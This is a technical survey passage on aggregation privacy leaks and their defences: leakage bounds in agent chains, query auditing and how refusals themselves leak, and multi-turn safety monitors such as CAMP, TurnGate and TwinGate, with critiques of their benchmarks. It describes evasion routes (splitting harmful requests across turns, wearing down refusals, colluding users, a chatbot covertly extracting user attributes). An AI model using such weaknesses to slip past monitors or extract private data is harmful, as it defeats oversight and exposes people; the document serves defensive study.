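In other systems, agents pass work along a line and the user sees only the last agent's output. Asif and Amiri studied chains in which each agent has its own secret, such as a confidential policy, and its output may reveal at most a set amount about that secret. They call the limit for agent i εᵢ and prove that, in a chain of N agents,

total leakage ≤ 2ᴺ⁻¹ε₁ + … + 2εₙ₋₁ + εₙ

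With five agents and a limit of 0.1 bits each, the bound is 3.1 bits. Asif and Amiri conclude that small leaks grow exponentially along the chain and that the earliest agents matter most.

The doubling comes from the method of proof, however. Their assumptions also give a much lower bound. The last agent's output reveals at most εₙ about its own secret. Anything it reveals about earlier secrets must have reached it through the previous agent's output, which is itself the final output of a shorter chain. Repeating this argument back to the first agent gives

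total leakage ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

or 0.5 bits in the example. Limits on single agents do add up to a limit on the whole here, but only because the secrets are independent of each other and the reader sees nothing except the final output. A reader who also saw the messages between agents could be in the same position as someone who has both the coin flip R and S xor R.

In Asif and Amiri's experiments, longer chains of agents leaked more. For a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model answering medical questions, the average leakage estimate rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. They take this as support for their theorem, but the figure averages what each agent's output reveals about that agent's own secret, so it doesn't measure whether leaks compound from one agent to the next.

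The training that reduced leakage in chains of two agents also reduced it in the longest chain, which had five. There it cut the estimate to 0.14 and raised the share of attacks that failed from 21% to 70%, while the share of medical questions answered correctly fell from 87% to 81%.

### Where the facts come from

How much an output filter can do depends on where the combined facts come from. If they come from the model's own responses, as with the firm's personnel records or Patil and colleagues' agents, the filter can withhold any of them, but it is hard to determine which ones it should withhold. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, distinguishes between inference, where something unstated can be deduced from one response, and composition, where deducing it takes two or more. A sufficiently capable per-response filter could catch inference but not composition.

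Even everyday messages may contain clues to personal details. *InferPriv* (2026) investigates whether recipients can infer sensitive facts about a user from what an assistant writes on the user's behalf. Earlier tests mostly looked for facts that an assistant disclosed directly, so an assistant could pass them while still revealing a good deal indirectly.

If the facts come from public sources, the filter can only stop the model from finding and combining them, and the reader can use another model or do the work by hand. Having to do the work by hand still gives some protection, since Lermen and colleagues estimate that their model does in minutes what could take an investigator hours. Removing the facts requires action at the source. Chen and colleagues profiled 30 volunteers and helped some of them file erasure requests, which led publishers to take down the original pages and copies of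 them. An easier defence, planting text on a personal page to confuse any model that reads it, was almost entirely ineffective.

The facts may also come from the user's own messages. An assistant's questions may lead a user who mentions knee pain to say when, where and during which sport the injury happened. Ko and colleagues examined 30 ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people, after masking names, email addresses and file paths. A model correctly named one member of the group by combining clues about work, location and the timing of events with public career histories. From the other conversations, it could narrow down the candidates but not identify a person.

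A chatbot can also draw out such details deliberately. Staab and colleagues simulated conversations in which a chatbot had hidden instructions to learn where users lived, their age and their sex, and the users had instructions not to reveal any of these. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed 59% of the attributes correctly. An output filter would have checked only the chatbot's friendly questions. Screening the model's responses can't keep these facts from the service, which receives them before the model replies. Masking tools and conversation scores such as CAMP instead examine what users write.

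## Refusing a question because of earlier answers

When the facts come from a system's own records, the system can calculate what a new answer would reveal in combination with earlier ones, and refuse if the combination would expose someone. Database researchers call this query auditing. It is the exact version of a stateful filter, because it calculates whether the answers determine anyone's record. For some kinds of question, this calculation is quick. Liu and colleagues instead trained a model to recognise dangerous sequences of questions, and it missed some of them.

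### Checking afterwards and deciding on the spot

An offline auditor takes a finished list of questions and answers and checks whether they gave away anything forbidden. An online auditor receives questions one at a time and decides whether to answer each. Nabar, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2008) note in *A Survey of Query Auditing Techniques for Data Privacy* that offline techniques can often be extended to online auditing.

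Abowd and colleagues' study of the 2010 census was in effect a huge offline audit, because it tested whether tables that were already public determined the records behind them. An offline audit cannot retract an answer, but it can show an operator what went wrong and who asked. *Auditing SQL Queries* (Motwani, Nabar and Thomas, 2008) studies a version in which the operator specifies which part of a database should have stayed confidential, and the auditor decides whether a batch of queries is suspicious. The paper considers several definitions of "suspicious", which differ in how much disclosure they are sure to detect and how practical they are to check.

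An online auditor can prevent the disclosure, but unlike an offline one, it has to decide whether to answer each question before later questions arrive, and people see its refusals.

### The test for sums

*Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases* (Chin and Ozsoyoglu, 1982) introduced a compact way to store a user's past questions and check a new one against them. The method, Audit Expert, handles sums, and therefore also averages over groups of known size.

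The auditor writes each answered question as a row with one entry per person, 1 for people in the group and 0 for everyone else. The row space contains every row that can be made from these by adding, subtracting and multiplying by constants. If it contains a row with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere (a unit vector), the same steps applied to the answers give that person's value. If it does not contain a person's unit vector, other values for that person would fit the answers equally well. The auditor therefore refuses a new question if adding its row would bring anyone's unit vector into the row space.

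At the 12-person firm, with the newest employee last, the two questions about medical leave look like this:

| | Row |
|---|---|
| All staff | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| Joined before this year | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 |
| First row minus second | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 |

The auditor answers the first question and refuses the second, and it would do the same for salaries. If someone had already asked the second question, it would refuse the first.

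The test also catches combinations that are much harder to notice than one subtraction. Adam and Wortmann (1989), in a survey of database security methods, give an example with five people and four totals (ignoring the firm's minimum group size):

x₁ + x₂,  x₃ + x₄,  x₁ + x₃ + x₅,  x₂ + x₄ + x₅

Adding the last two totals and subtracting the first two gives twice x₅. The auditor answers three of the questions and refuses the fourth. An older stateful rule limits how many people any two groups may share, but no two of these groups share more than one person, so even the strictest useful version would allow all four questions.

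To run the test, the auditor simplifies the stored rows by elimination, the method taught at school for solving simultaneous equations. Any exposed person then appears as a row with a single non-zero entry. Adam and Wortmann estimated that each new question takes at most on the order of L² steps for a database of L people. That is about 144 steps for 12 people and a trillion for a million people, so they considered the method suitable only for small databases. Computers are much faster now, but an assistant that ran this test before each reply would still be slow on national data.

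The test protects only the quantities the operator lists. Suppose the firm's total salary bill is £492,000 before Ann's promotion and £495,000 after it, and nobody else's pay has changed. The auditor treats her old and new salaries as separate unknowns. The two totals don't reveal either salary, so it allows both answers, and everyone who knows about the promotion learns that her raise was £3,000. An operator who thinks raises are private has to add them to the list of forbidden rows.

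### Yes-or-no values and other kinds of question

The test is complete only for values that could be any number. Whether somebody took medical leave is either 0 or 1, and this extra knowledge can expose people whom the test considers safe. An answer of "12 of 12" exposes everyone at once. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives a subtler example with four people:

x + y + w = 1,  y + z = 1,  x + z = 1

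These equations have only one solution when each value must be 0 or 1, although they would have infinitely many if the values could be any numbers. The last two equations make x and y equal. If both were 1, the first total would be at least 2, so both are 0, and w and z are 1.

An auditor for yes-or-no values must determine whether anyone has the same value in every solution. Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan proved in 2003 that this problem is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. This result concerns the worst case. A computer can check all 4,096 possibilities for the 12-person firm immediately, and larger cases may also be manageable, but the operator of a large system cannot count on a quick decision for every question.

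Shmatikov also describes a shortcut from the same work, which is to check whether each person has a partner who has the opposite value and appears in exactly the same questions. If so, swapping the partners' values would not change any answer, so the answers cannot reveal who has which value. This check is easy, but an auditor that relies on it will refuse some safe questions.

For questions about the highest value in a group, the auditor gives each person a cap, which is the lowest answer to any question that included them. An answer exposes somebody's value when exactly one member of the group has that answer as their cap. If the highest salary among Ann and Ben is £90,000 and the highest among Ann and Cal is £40,000, Ann's cap is £40,000, so Ben must earn £90,000. Ann and Cal both have a cap of £40,000, so neither's salary is certain.

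This check and the one for sums are both fast. But no polynomial-time algorithm can audit a mixture of sums and maximums unless P = NP, according to a proof cited in Xiong's slides, *Statistical Databases Query Auditing*. So an assistant that can audit two types of question separately may not be able to offer both safely.

Jonsson and Krokhin (2008), in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*, identified which types of question an auditor can check in polynomial time when each value comes from a finite list. They showed that checking any other type is coNP-complete if a conjecture about constraint problems is true, which Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk independently proved in 2017. Jonsson and Krokhin also considered auditors that object when the answers narrow somebody's value to a few possibilities. For some types of question, checking whether a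 value is certain takes polynomial time, but checking whether only two possibilities remain is coNP-complete.

### What a refusal gives away

A natural way to build an online auditor is unsafe because its refusals can reveal the secret. In this design, the auditor computes the true answer, runs the offline check on it together with the past answers, and refuses if the check finds a disclosure.

Shmatikov credits the standard example to Kobbi Nissim. A user asks for the sum of three people's numbers and learns that it is 15. The user then asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor refuses because the answer would reveal somebody's number. If the largest were above 5, say 7, the user would not know whose it was, and many combinations of the other two would be possible. The answer would reveal somebody's number only if the largest were exactly 5, because then all three would have to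 be 5. The user can therefore infer all three numbers from the refusal.

Leaks of this kind can also build up over several questions. In another of Nissim's examples, the values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor tries to stop anyone from learning a value to within 1. It refuses to give d₁ + d₂, so the user concludes that both values are near 0 or both are near 100. The auditor doesn't count this refusal as a disclosure, so it treats the next answer, that d₂ + d₃ is 50, as harmless and reveals it. But d₂ can then no longer be near 100, so the user learns that d₁ and d₂ are both between 0 and 1, and that d₃ is between 49 and 50.

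Kenthapadi reports in his doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, that earlier work had overlooked this problem, and that attackers could use some previously proposed auditors to expose a large fraction of the people in the data. Xiong points out that adding random refusals does not remove the leak, and that the auditor also has to keep a record of the questions it refused at random and recognise reworded versions of them. Otherwise a user could repeat a question until it got past the random refusals.

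### Refusals that anyone could predict

In *Denials leak information*, the journal version of a 2005 paper, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2014) keep refusals from leaking information by restricting what the auditor may use to decide whether to refuse. It may not use the true answer to the new question. An auditor is simulatable if someone who has only the past questions, the past answers and the new question could always predict whether it will refuse. The user already has all of this information, and so learns nothing new from a refusal.

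Audit Expert already meets this definition. Its decisions depend only on who is in each group, not on past answers, so anyone who knows the groups can repeat its calculation.

For other questions, a simulatable auditor considers every dataset that fits the past answers and refuses if the new answer would expose somebody in any of them. Suppose the highest salary among Ann, Ben and Cal is £60,000, and a manager asks for the highest among Ann and Ben. An answer below £60,000 would show that Cal earns £60,000, while an answer of £60,000 would leave everyone's salary uncertain. An auditor that refused only when the answer was lower would reveal Cal's salary by refusing, so a simulatable auditor refuses in both cases. The outcome depends only on how the new answer ranks among the earlier ones, so after t answers the auditor has to test at most 2t + 1 figures: each earlier answer, one figure in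 each gap between them, and one above and one below them all.

As a result, the auditor refuses many questions whose true answers would have been harmless. After giving the sum of three numbers, it must always refuse to give the largest, because the three could be equal whatever their sum, and the largest would then reveal all of them.

With yes-or-no values, even the first count could expose everyone, because every member of staff might have taken medical leave. A simulatable auditor that allows for this possibility has to refuse that count and every other one. Audit Expert answered the first count only because it treated medical leave as if it could be any number.

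An auditor that protects only exact values also protects too little, because it will let a user work out a salary to within a pound. It could instead track the highest and lowest value each person could have and refuse when the range becomes too narrow. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* describes existing methods for this as slow and memory-intensive, and proposes updating earlier results instead of solving everything again for each question. However, a range doesn't show which values in it are likely.

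Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore defined disclosure probabilistically, as occurring when the answers change the probability of somebody's value by too much. The auditor draws random datasets that fit the past answers and computes the answer each would give to the new question. It refuses if too many of these simulated answers would lead to a disclosure, so it still decides without using the true answer.

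Under this definition, the firm's assistant can again give a count. If a manager thinks each employee is as likely as not to have taken leave, an answer of 7 of 12 raises the probability for each from 50% to 58%. An answer of 0 or 12 would expose everyone, but the chance of that is only 1 in 2,048, which the operator may accept. Any answer to the follow-up question about the 11 longer-serving staff would reveal whether the newest employee took leave, so the auditor would still refuse that question.

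The auditor must assume a starting belief to draw its datasets from, so the guarantee does not cover a manager who already knows that a flu outbreak made most of the office sick.

### How much the auditor can still answer

Refusals that don't depend on the hidden data can't leak it, but this rule is stricter than necessary. An auditor can let the data influence a refusal if it controls what the refusal reveals. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (Lu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2014) describes an auditor that works out everything a user can learn from a refusal and takes it into account when auditing later questions. In the example with values between 0 and 100, this auditor would record that the refusal reveals d₁ and d₂ to be both very low or both very high, so it would recognise the danger in the next question. The method covers mixtures of sums, maximums, minimums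 and deviations, but it requires solving a series of optimisation problems.

Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, were the first to analyse how useful an auditor remains. They found that a large database can answer questions about sums with few refusals when only exact values are protected. They also built efficient auditors for maximums and mixtures of maximums and minimums, under both the exact and the probabilistic definitions.

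For sums over n people's values, an auditor can give at most n − 1 answers that do not follow from earlier ones, because n such answers would determine everybody's value. A database of a million people may never reach that limit, but the firm reaches it after 11 such answers. From then on, the assistant can only give figures that users could already work out from earlier answers.

Which figures the auditor refuses depends on who asks first. If a manager asks for the total salary of the 11 longer-serving staff, the auditor has to refuse the total for all 12 to everyone who shares that history, even though a budget needs the total for all 12. If the assistant has instead released the total for all 12 and a thirteenth person joins, it has to withhold the new total until a fourteenth joins, because subtracting the old total would reveal the newcomer's pay.

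An operator can avoid this element of chance by choosing in advance which questions to allow. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* reports that Audit Expert needs much less time and storage when used in this static way, which makes it practical for large databases too. But choosing well is difficult. Chin and Ozsoyoglu proved that giving users as much information as possible without exposing anybody is an NP-complete problem.

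If all groups are equally worth asking about, however, the firm has a simple best choice. It splits its staff into two halves of six and gives totals only for groups with the same number of people from each half. This is safe because all these totals would stay the same if everyone in one half earned £100 more and everyone in the other half £100 less. The rule allows 923 of the 4,095 possible groups, and a theorem Paul Erdős proved in 1945 implies that no safe rule allows more. With 1,000 people, a safe rule can allow at most about 2.5% of the possible groups.

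A filter without memory could enforce this rule, since it only has to check the group in the current question. The rule also allows a much wider choice of groups than dividing the staff into fixed blocks. But few of the 923 groups would be departments or anything else a manager would want to know about, and the rule gives no protection against someone who already knows one salary.

### What the record leaves out

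That last weakness is serious because every manager knows their own salary, which amounts to an extra row missing from the auditor's matrix. Once the assistant has given 11 independent totals, a manager can use that row to work out everyone's pay. The operator can add each manager's own salary to that manager's record, and Adam and Wortmann say an administrator can give Audit Expert such information. But the record would also need to include any salary that somebody mentioned over lunch. Adam and Wortmann rate the method's robustness as very low, partly because it releases figures about very small groups.

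They also suggest that sums are often less dangerous than the theory implies, because an attacker has to know exactly who is in each group. That is rare in most applications, but at a firm of 12 everybody knows who is in each group.

Outside knowledge can also be a general rule. Lipton and Wong (1984) warned that experts may know relationships between columns that an administrator does not, and that commonly known facts can allow other inferences. For example, if everybody on the same grade earns the same salary, the total for three people on one grade reveals what each of them earns, although no unit vector has appeared. An auditor could include the pay scale in its equations, but somebody would have to think of adding it.

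The record can also miss what other people have asked. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) lists collusion and the burden of keeping track of past queries as the two main problems with restricting queries. The operator faces a trade-off even when it knows who every user is. If the assistant keeps a separate history for each manager, two managers can ask one question each and subtract the answers. A single history for the whole firm would prevent this, but then all the managers share the same 11 answers, and one person's idle questions can use up answers the payroll department needs.

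### From rows to free text

Auditing also works fairly well for an assistant that translates questions into database queries. The auditor should check the query the database will run rather than the sentence the manager typed, because the language model may have mistranslated the sentence. The operator also has to stop the model from adding figures that the manager didn't request, since each extra total adds another row.

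*Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) points out that two differently worded queries can mean the same thing, and that in a sufficiently rich query language no algorithm can always tell whether they do. Looking up which people each query covers avoids comparing the wording, but it can make refusals leak information again.

Suppose the assistant has given the total salary of all 12 staff. A manager then asks for the total salary of everyone except those who joined this year and took medical leave. If the only employee who joined this year took no leave, the question covers all 12 staff, and the assistant repeats the earlier total. If that employee did take leave, the question covers the other 11, and the auditor refuses, so the response reveals whether the employee took leave. Audit Expert's rule is simulatable only when users already know who is in each group, and here membership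 depends on a confidential column. The operator could ban confidential columns from the conditions, but that would also prevent users from comparing the average pay of staff who did and did not take leave. The alternative is to check every group that the condition might describe.

There is no agreed way to turn many questions to an assistant into equations that an auditor can check. For example, "Who in accounts could use some help before the end of the year?" calls for a judgement based on sick leave, workloads and perhaps old emails. The reply might reveal that somebody is struggling without stating any figure. An auditor would need a list of everything the reply implies, which requires measuring leakage in free text, the same problem that defeats filters without memory. Trained models can estimate what a series of replies gives away, but they lose the auditor's main advantage, that it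 never misses a disclosure when its assumptions hold.

Language models can also reveal protected information while refusing a request. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports an experiment with 895 attempts to extract a protected value from models that had it in their context. The value appeared in 52 final answers, and in 27 of those the model quoted it while refusing the request. Three of the nine setups never leaked. A per-response filter that searched for the protected value could have caught the 27 refusals that contained it.

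Refusing a question because of earlier answers would not catch subtler leaks. In the secret-word experiments in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, models told to conceal a word avoided it so strongly that, for all but one model, their stories resembled the word less than unrelated stories did. Someone who knew this could use the avoidance as a clue.

Kenthapadi and colleagues' definition suggests a better design: deciding whether to refuse before involving any component that has seen the records. A separate program would see only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, and the model would get access to the records only if that program approved. A refusal then couldn't quote a diagnosis or depend on one. The same separation would have to apply even when there is nothing to hide. Suppose a manager asks whether Ann took medical leave. If the assistant says "no" for colleagues who took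 none but refuses to discuss the others, the manager can infer from a refusal that she did. The assistant therefore has to refuse for all 12 people, including those who would have been happy for it to say no.

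## Monitors that score a whole conversation

A session monitor, the approximate alternative to exact auditing, is a formula or a trained classifier that scores the conversation so far. It can handle ordinary prose but offers no guarantee. Its value depends on how many harmful conversations it misses and how many harmless ones it interrupts.

### What a monitor remembers

Some monitors reread the whole transcript at every turn, while others keep a shorter record of the conversation. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes several recent designs. SafeDream carries a running estimate of safety from turn to turn, THRD combines the risk of each turn with signals from the history, and G-Guard uses a graph to connect a user's apparent intentions across turns.

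Reducing a conversation to a single score can lose the information needed to detect harm. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) criticises designs that do this, and cites an analysis showing that an average of per-turn risks can't be enough. An average is never higher than the riskiest turn, so if every turn looks harmless, the average does too. Adding up the risks would eventually flag any long conversation. A useful monitor has to judge what the turns mean together.

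Monitors also differ in what a high score triggers. The response can be mild, such as hiding some personal details or asking what the user is trying to do, or severe, such as withholding the reply, ending the conversation or blocking the account. An operator can tolerate more false alarms when the response is milder.

### Masking details that a user has revealed

CAMP, the system that Panjwani proposes, protects users who reveal themselves bit by bit to an assistant that runs on another company's model. It sits between the user and that model and handles each new message in five steps:

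1. Microsoft Presidio, with extra patterns for details such as salaries and street addresses, finds personal details in the message.
2. CAMP adds any new type of detail to a list for the conversation.
3. It calculates a score from the list.
4. If the score is at least 2.0, it replaces the real details throughout the conversation with invented ones, always using the same substitute for the same detail, and sends the rewritten version to the outside model.
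5. When the reply arrives, it puts the real details back before the user sees it.

A few details, such as social security and card numbers, never go out, whatever the score.

Each type of detail has a weight, such as 0.60 for a name and 0.30 for an employer. The weight grows by 30% for every other type on the list, so the score rises faster than the number of details. For the bank customer in Panjwani's example, it rises like this:

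| Details so far | Sum of weights × multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.60 × 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Name, city | 1.10 × 1.3 | 1.43 |
| Name, city, employer | 1.40 × 1.6 | 2.24 |
| Name, city, employer, income | 2.00 × 1.9 | 3.80 |

CAMP therefore starts masking when the customer mentions the employer.

CAMP's score depends only on how many types of detail appear and what weight each type has. Panjwani presents it as a graph of which types occur together, but the graph links every type to every other. Some dangerous combinations get low scores. A name and a medical condition score 1.89, so the outside model can receive a named person's diagnosis unmasked. The birth date, postcode and sex that identified Governor Weld would also pass, because sex has no weight and the other two score 1.82 if the postcode counts as a location. The score also ignores how rare a detail is, so a village counts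 the same as New York.

Panjwani wrote four conversations to test CAMP and compared it with Presidio working on one message at a time. The table gives the paper's count of the types of personal detail that reached the outside model.

| Conversation | Turns | Presidio alone | CAMP | Turn when CAMP starts masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 8 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Hiring | 7 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Finance | 8 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
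| General | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The outside model's replies still made sense, and CAMP restored the real details correctly every time.

The zeros overstate CAMP's protection, because CAMP sends messages unchanged until the score reaches the threshold. Panjwani also tried a threshold of 1.5, which made masking in the general conversation begin at turn 3. No single type of detail can score 1.5, so the user must have revealed at least two types by then. With the threshold at 2.0, CAMP sent those details unmasked. Rewriting the history later doesn't remove them from the outside company's logs, which CAMP is supposed to protect against. Someone with those logs could match the early requests to the rewritten ones and attach the real name to anything CAMP had failed to mask.

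The comparison is also weaker evidence for the value of memory than it seems. CAMP finds each detail by examining a single message, so a stateless filter with the same patterns could replace every detail as soon as it appeared and let through nothing that CAMP can detect. Memory allows CAMP to leave details alone in conversations that never become risky and to keep its substitutes consistent, which improves usefulness but not protection.

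Neither approach catches a detail that the user only implies, such as an employer the user doesn't name but hints at by describing the workplace. Panjwani acknowledges this limitation, which is serious because GPT-4 inferred such details well from Reddit comments.

### Drift, disclosure and compliance

CAMP tracks what users reveal about themselves. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) also track what the assistant reveals. They call the general problem "conversational risk accumulation" and measure it with three signals.

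The drift signal compares the conversation's current content with its original purpose, using numerical representations of their meaning. It rises as the topic moves away from that purpose.

The disclosure signal comes closest to measuring aggregation. Software identifies the people, organisations and places in the assistant's replies and records which facts the replies contain about each, such as a person's name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. Each fact has a weight, from 0.05 if it is public to 0.35 if it is highly restricted. The system adds the weights of the recorded facts and multiplies the total by the square of the fraction of possible facts recorded. Three facts out of six count at a quarter of their weight, and all six count in full, so the last few facts raise the signal most.

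The compliance signal rises when the assistant refuses less often than it did earlier in the conversation. Mishra and colleagues detect refusals by looking for keywords, which is a crude method. On 200 test turns, the keyword labels agreed with those of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, only 11.5% of the time.

After scaling the signals, they combine them in a weighted sum:

risk = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × compliance

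They suggest that the system respond to a high score first with a warning and a request to clarify, then with extra confirmation steps, then by switching to a more cautious model. If the risk persists, the system would end the conversation and save a record for review.

To test the score, they generated 1,200 conversations with eight user turns each. In the harmful half, the user assembles prohibited instructions from pieces, gradually wears down the assistant's refusals, or collects facts about a person. Each of these three types has harmless counterparts on similar topics. The third type makes this one of the few tests of a monitor on personal data.

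The usual measure for such a test is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The weighted sum got 0.598. To catch 90% of the harmful conversations, it would have had to flag two thirds of the harmless ones.

Most of the failure came from personal data, where the AUROC was 0.159, far worse than guessing. The harmless conversations of this type are about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, while the harmful ones are about invented private people. The disclosure signal counts disclosed facts without measuring whether disclosing them harms anyone. Replies about Curie contain many names and places that the software recognises, so the signal rated them as more dangerous. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend the signal only for settings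 such as companies with structured employee records.

They also trained a small neural network, CRA-Net, to combine the three signals with other measurements, such as the length of each reply. It scored 0.993 overall, but the benchmark's conversations came from only 75 text templates, and the network had partly learned to recognise them. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the templates, the network's score fell to 0.829. A second version, trained to ignore which type of harm a conversation involved, scored 0.919 on both the original and the paraphrased templates. The table gives the AUROC for each type of harm.

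| Scorer and wording | Assembling instructions | Wearing down refusals | Collecting personal facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, original | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.159 |
| CRA-Net, original | 0.959 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CRA-Net, paraphrased | 0.417 | 0.895 | 0.867 |
| Second version, paraphrased | 0.735 | 0.996 | 0.979 |

The good results for personal facts depend on training on that type of conversation. When the researchers left it out of CRA-Net's training, the model's AUROC on that type was 0.000, meaning it rated every harmless conversation as more harmful than every harmful one. Training on four other types instead of two, with paraphrased text, raised the AUROC to 0.418, which is still worse than guessing.

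### High rankings and badly placed thresholds

Mishra and colleagues then tried the monitors on conversations that they describe as human-written. They took 750 harmful ones from CoSafe, a collection of attacks that escalate gradually, and 222 harmless ones from ShareGPT, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. Each conversation had three user turns. CRA-Net was trained only on generated conversations but still scored 0.919. They gave the full transcripts to two guard models, which are classifiers that companies train to recognise unsafe content. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scored 0.997.

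The harmful and harmless conversations come from different collections, so a classifier may do well partly by detecting differences in style. The weighted sum got 0.063. In a similar test, Mishra and colleagues found that ordinary chats shift between topics more than attacks do, which raises their drift signal.

A monitor that ranks conversations well is also of little use if its alarm threshold is wrong. At the threshold chosen on generated conversations, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the harmful human-written conversations and flagged 1.8% of the harmless ones. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful ones would have flagged 16.2% of the harmless ones.

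In another test, Mishra and colleagues used a benchmark with five types of harm to set the threshold for the second version of CRA-Net, then ran it on 1,000 ordinary ShareGPT chats. It flagged all 1,000 at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. They sensibly recommend using ordinary chats to set the threshold, but a monitor this sensitive to small changes in its threshold could easily fail when users or topics change.

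Some of their figures also contradict each other. They report that raising the threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 increased detection on the benchmark from 90% to 100%, but a higher threshold can't catch more of the same conversations. They also report that Qwen3Guard would flag every harmless human-written conversation when set to catch 90% of the harmful ones, which is impossible with an AUROC of 0.997.

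### Checking the reply before the user sees it

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents TurnGate, a monitor that reads the conversation so far, the new question and the assistant's draft reply. It is designed to block the first reply that would give the user enough information to do harm, but let earlier ones through.

The draft matters because the same question can lead to a vague answer or a detailed one. A monitor that reads only users' requests would treat a manager who asked about Ann's medical leave the same way whether the assistant had answered or refused.

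Shen and colleagues generated 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. They designed the harmless ones to use similar technical language, so that a monitor couldn't rely on alarming words. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to block harmful conversations at the right moment, penalizing it for blocking too early, too late or in a harmless conversation.

The table compares TurnGate with other monitors on conversations outside its training data. A harmful conversation counts as caught if the monitor blocked it at or before the point where it became harmful.

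| Monitor | Harmful conversations caught (%) | Harmless conversations blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 82.3 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.2, reading users' requests only | 58.8 | 35.2 |
| GPT-5.2, also reading the replies | 21.3 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 21.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

TurnGate had the best balance, though it interrupted one harmless conversation in six. Only about half of its catches came at exactly the right turn, and the rest were early.

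The table suggests that training matters more than seeing the draft reply, which Shen and colleagues emphasise. GPT-5.2 caught far fewer harmful conversations when it could read the replies than when it couldn't. The two set-ups used different instructions, so access to the replies may not have caused the drop, but the result shows that giving a strong model the full transcript isn't enough.

Qwen3Guard's result appears to conflict with the 0.997 that Mishra and colleagues reported for a smaller version of the same model, probably because the conversations differ. CoSafe's harmful conversations escalate, so a later turn may look dangerous by itself, whereas Shen and colleagues chose conversations in which each turn could look innocent. A guard model's score on one set is weak evidence of how well it detects combinations in another.

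TurnGate also misses more harmful conversations when it hasn't been trained on similar subjects. When trained only on chemistry, it missed 50.3% of the harmful cybersecurity conversations, compared with 20.8% when trained on cybersecurity. When trained only on cybersecurity, it missed 41.2% of the harmful chemistry conversations, compared with 11.8% when trained on chemistry.

### One user's separate conversations

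A monitor that starts over with each conversation can't connect the manager's March question about 12 staff with the June question about 11 staff. Keeping every message from every user would solve this, but the history would soon be too long for a model to read in full.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores a user's most suspicious requests. A classifier scores each request separately, and the system keeps up to 30 with the highest scores, whichever conversations they came from. A model then reads the stored requests together and decides whether the user is dangerous. If so, the system refuses any further requests. This covers separate conversations under the same account but does not by itself connect different accounts.

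In a study of biological and cybersecurity misuse, Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that stores a user's requests and judges them together. The simulated users made between 10 and 400 requests. Judging requests together instead of one at a time raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a version of Llama Guard that they had trained on this kind of request. They suggest that stronger models benefit more because they reason better about what they read. Storing the most suspicious requests also worked better than storing only the latest ones, which discards anything older. False alarms still rose considerably when most of a harmful user's requests were harmless.

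This design would probably work less well for personal data. It uses a per-request score to decide what to remember, so it needs some requests to look slightly suspicious. If someone asked 30 questions about a Reddit user's opinions of films, the scores would give it no basis for ranking them. Both of the manager's questions about medical leave might also score lower than an innocent question about somebody's illness, and drop out of the record before anyone could compare them.

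*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead stores a compact numerical representation of every request that reaches the service. It trains one model to give similar representations to requests that serve the same harmful aim, even if their topics differ. The system blocks a new request if its representation is close enough to that of an earlier one. Another model looks for near-identical earlier requests and repeats the decision made about them, so a common harmless question doesn't trigger an alarm just because many people ask it.

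On a stream of generated requests, TwinGate caught over 76% of harmful aims while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In a smaller test, its first block came on average between the second and third requests in a harmful series. A monitor that reads a fixed window of recent requests blocked more than 10% of harmless ones.

TwinGate's 0.2% false-refusal rate is per request, while TurnGate's 16.6% is per conversation, so the two aren't directly comparable. At TwinGate's rate, a user who sends 100 harmless requests has an 18% chance of at least one refusal, if mistakes occur independently. In the 76% figure, a harmful aim counts as caught if the system blocks any request that serves it, even one that comes after most of the useful replies.

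### Tests that don't require memory

Some benchmarks for conversation monitors can give high scores to programs that don't follow the conversation. In the full CoSafe collection, every gradually escalating conversation has three user turns and every other conversation has one. Mishra and colleagues point out that counting the turns gives a perfect AUROC of 1, so they matched the lengths in their own tests.

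The personal-data test has a similar weakness. GPT-4o-mini read the full transcripts and perfectly separated the harmful conversations from the harmless ones. But it could have done so just by recognising that Marie Curie is a famous scientist and that the invented targets are not. A per-response filter could make the same distinction from the first reply. A harder test would compare two conversations about the same private person, one of which stops before the facts are enough to identify that person.

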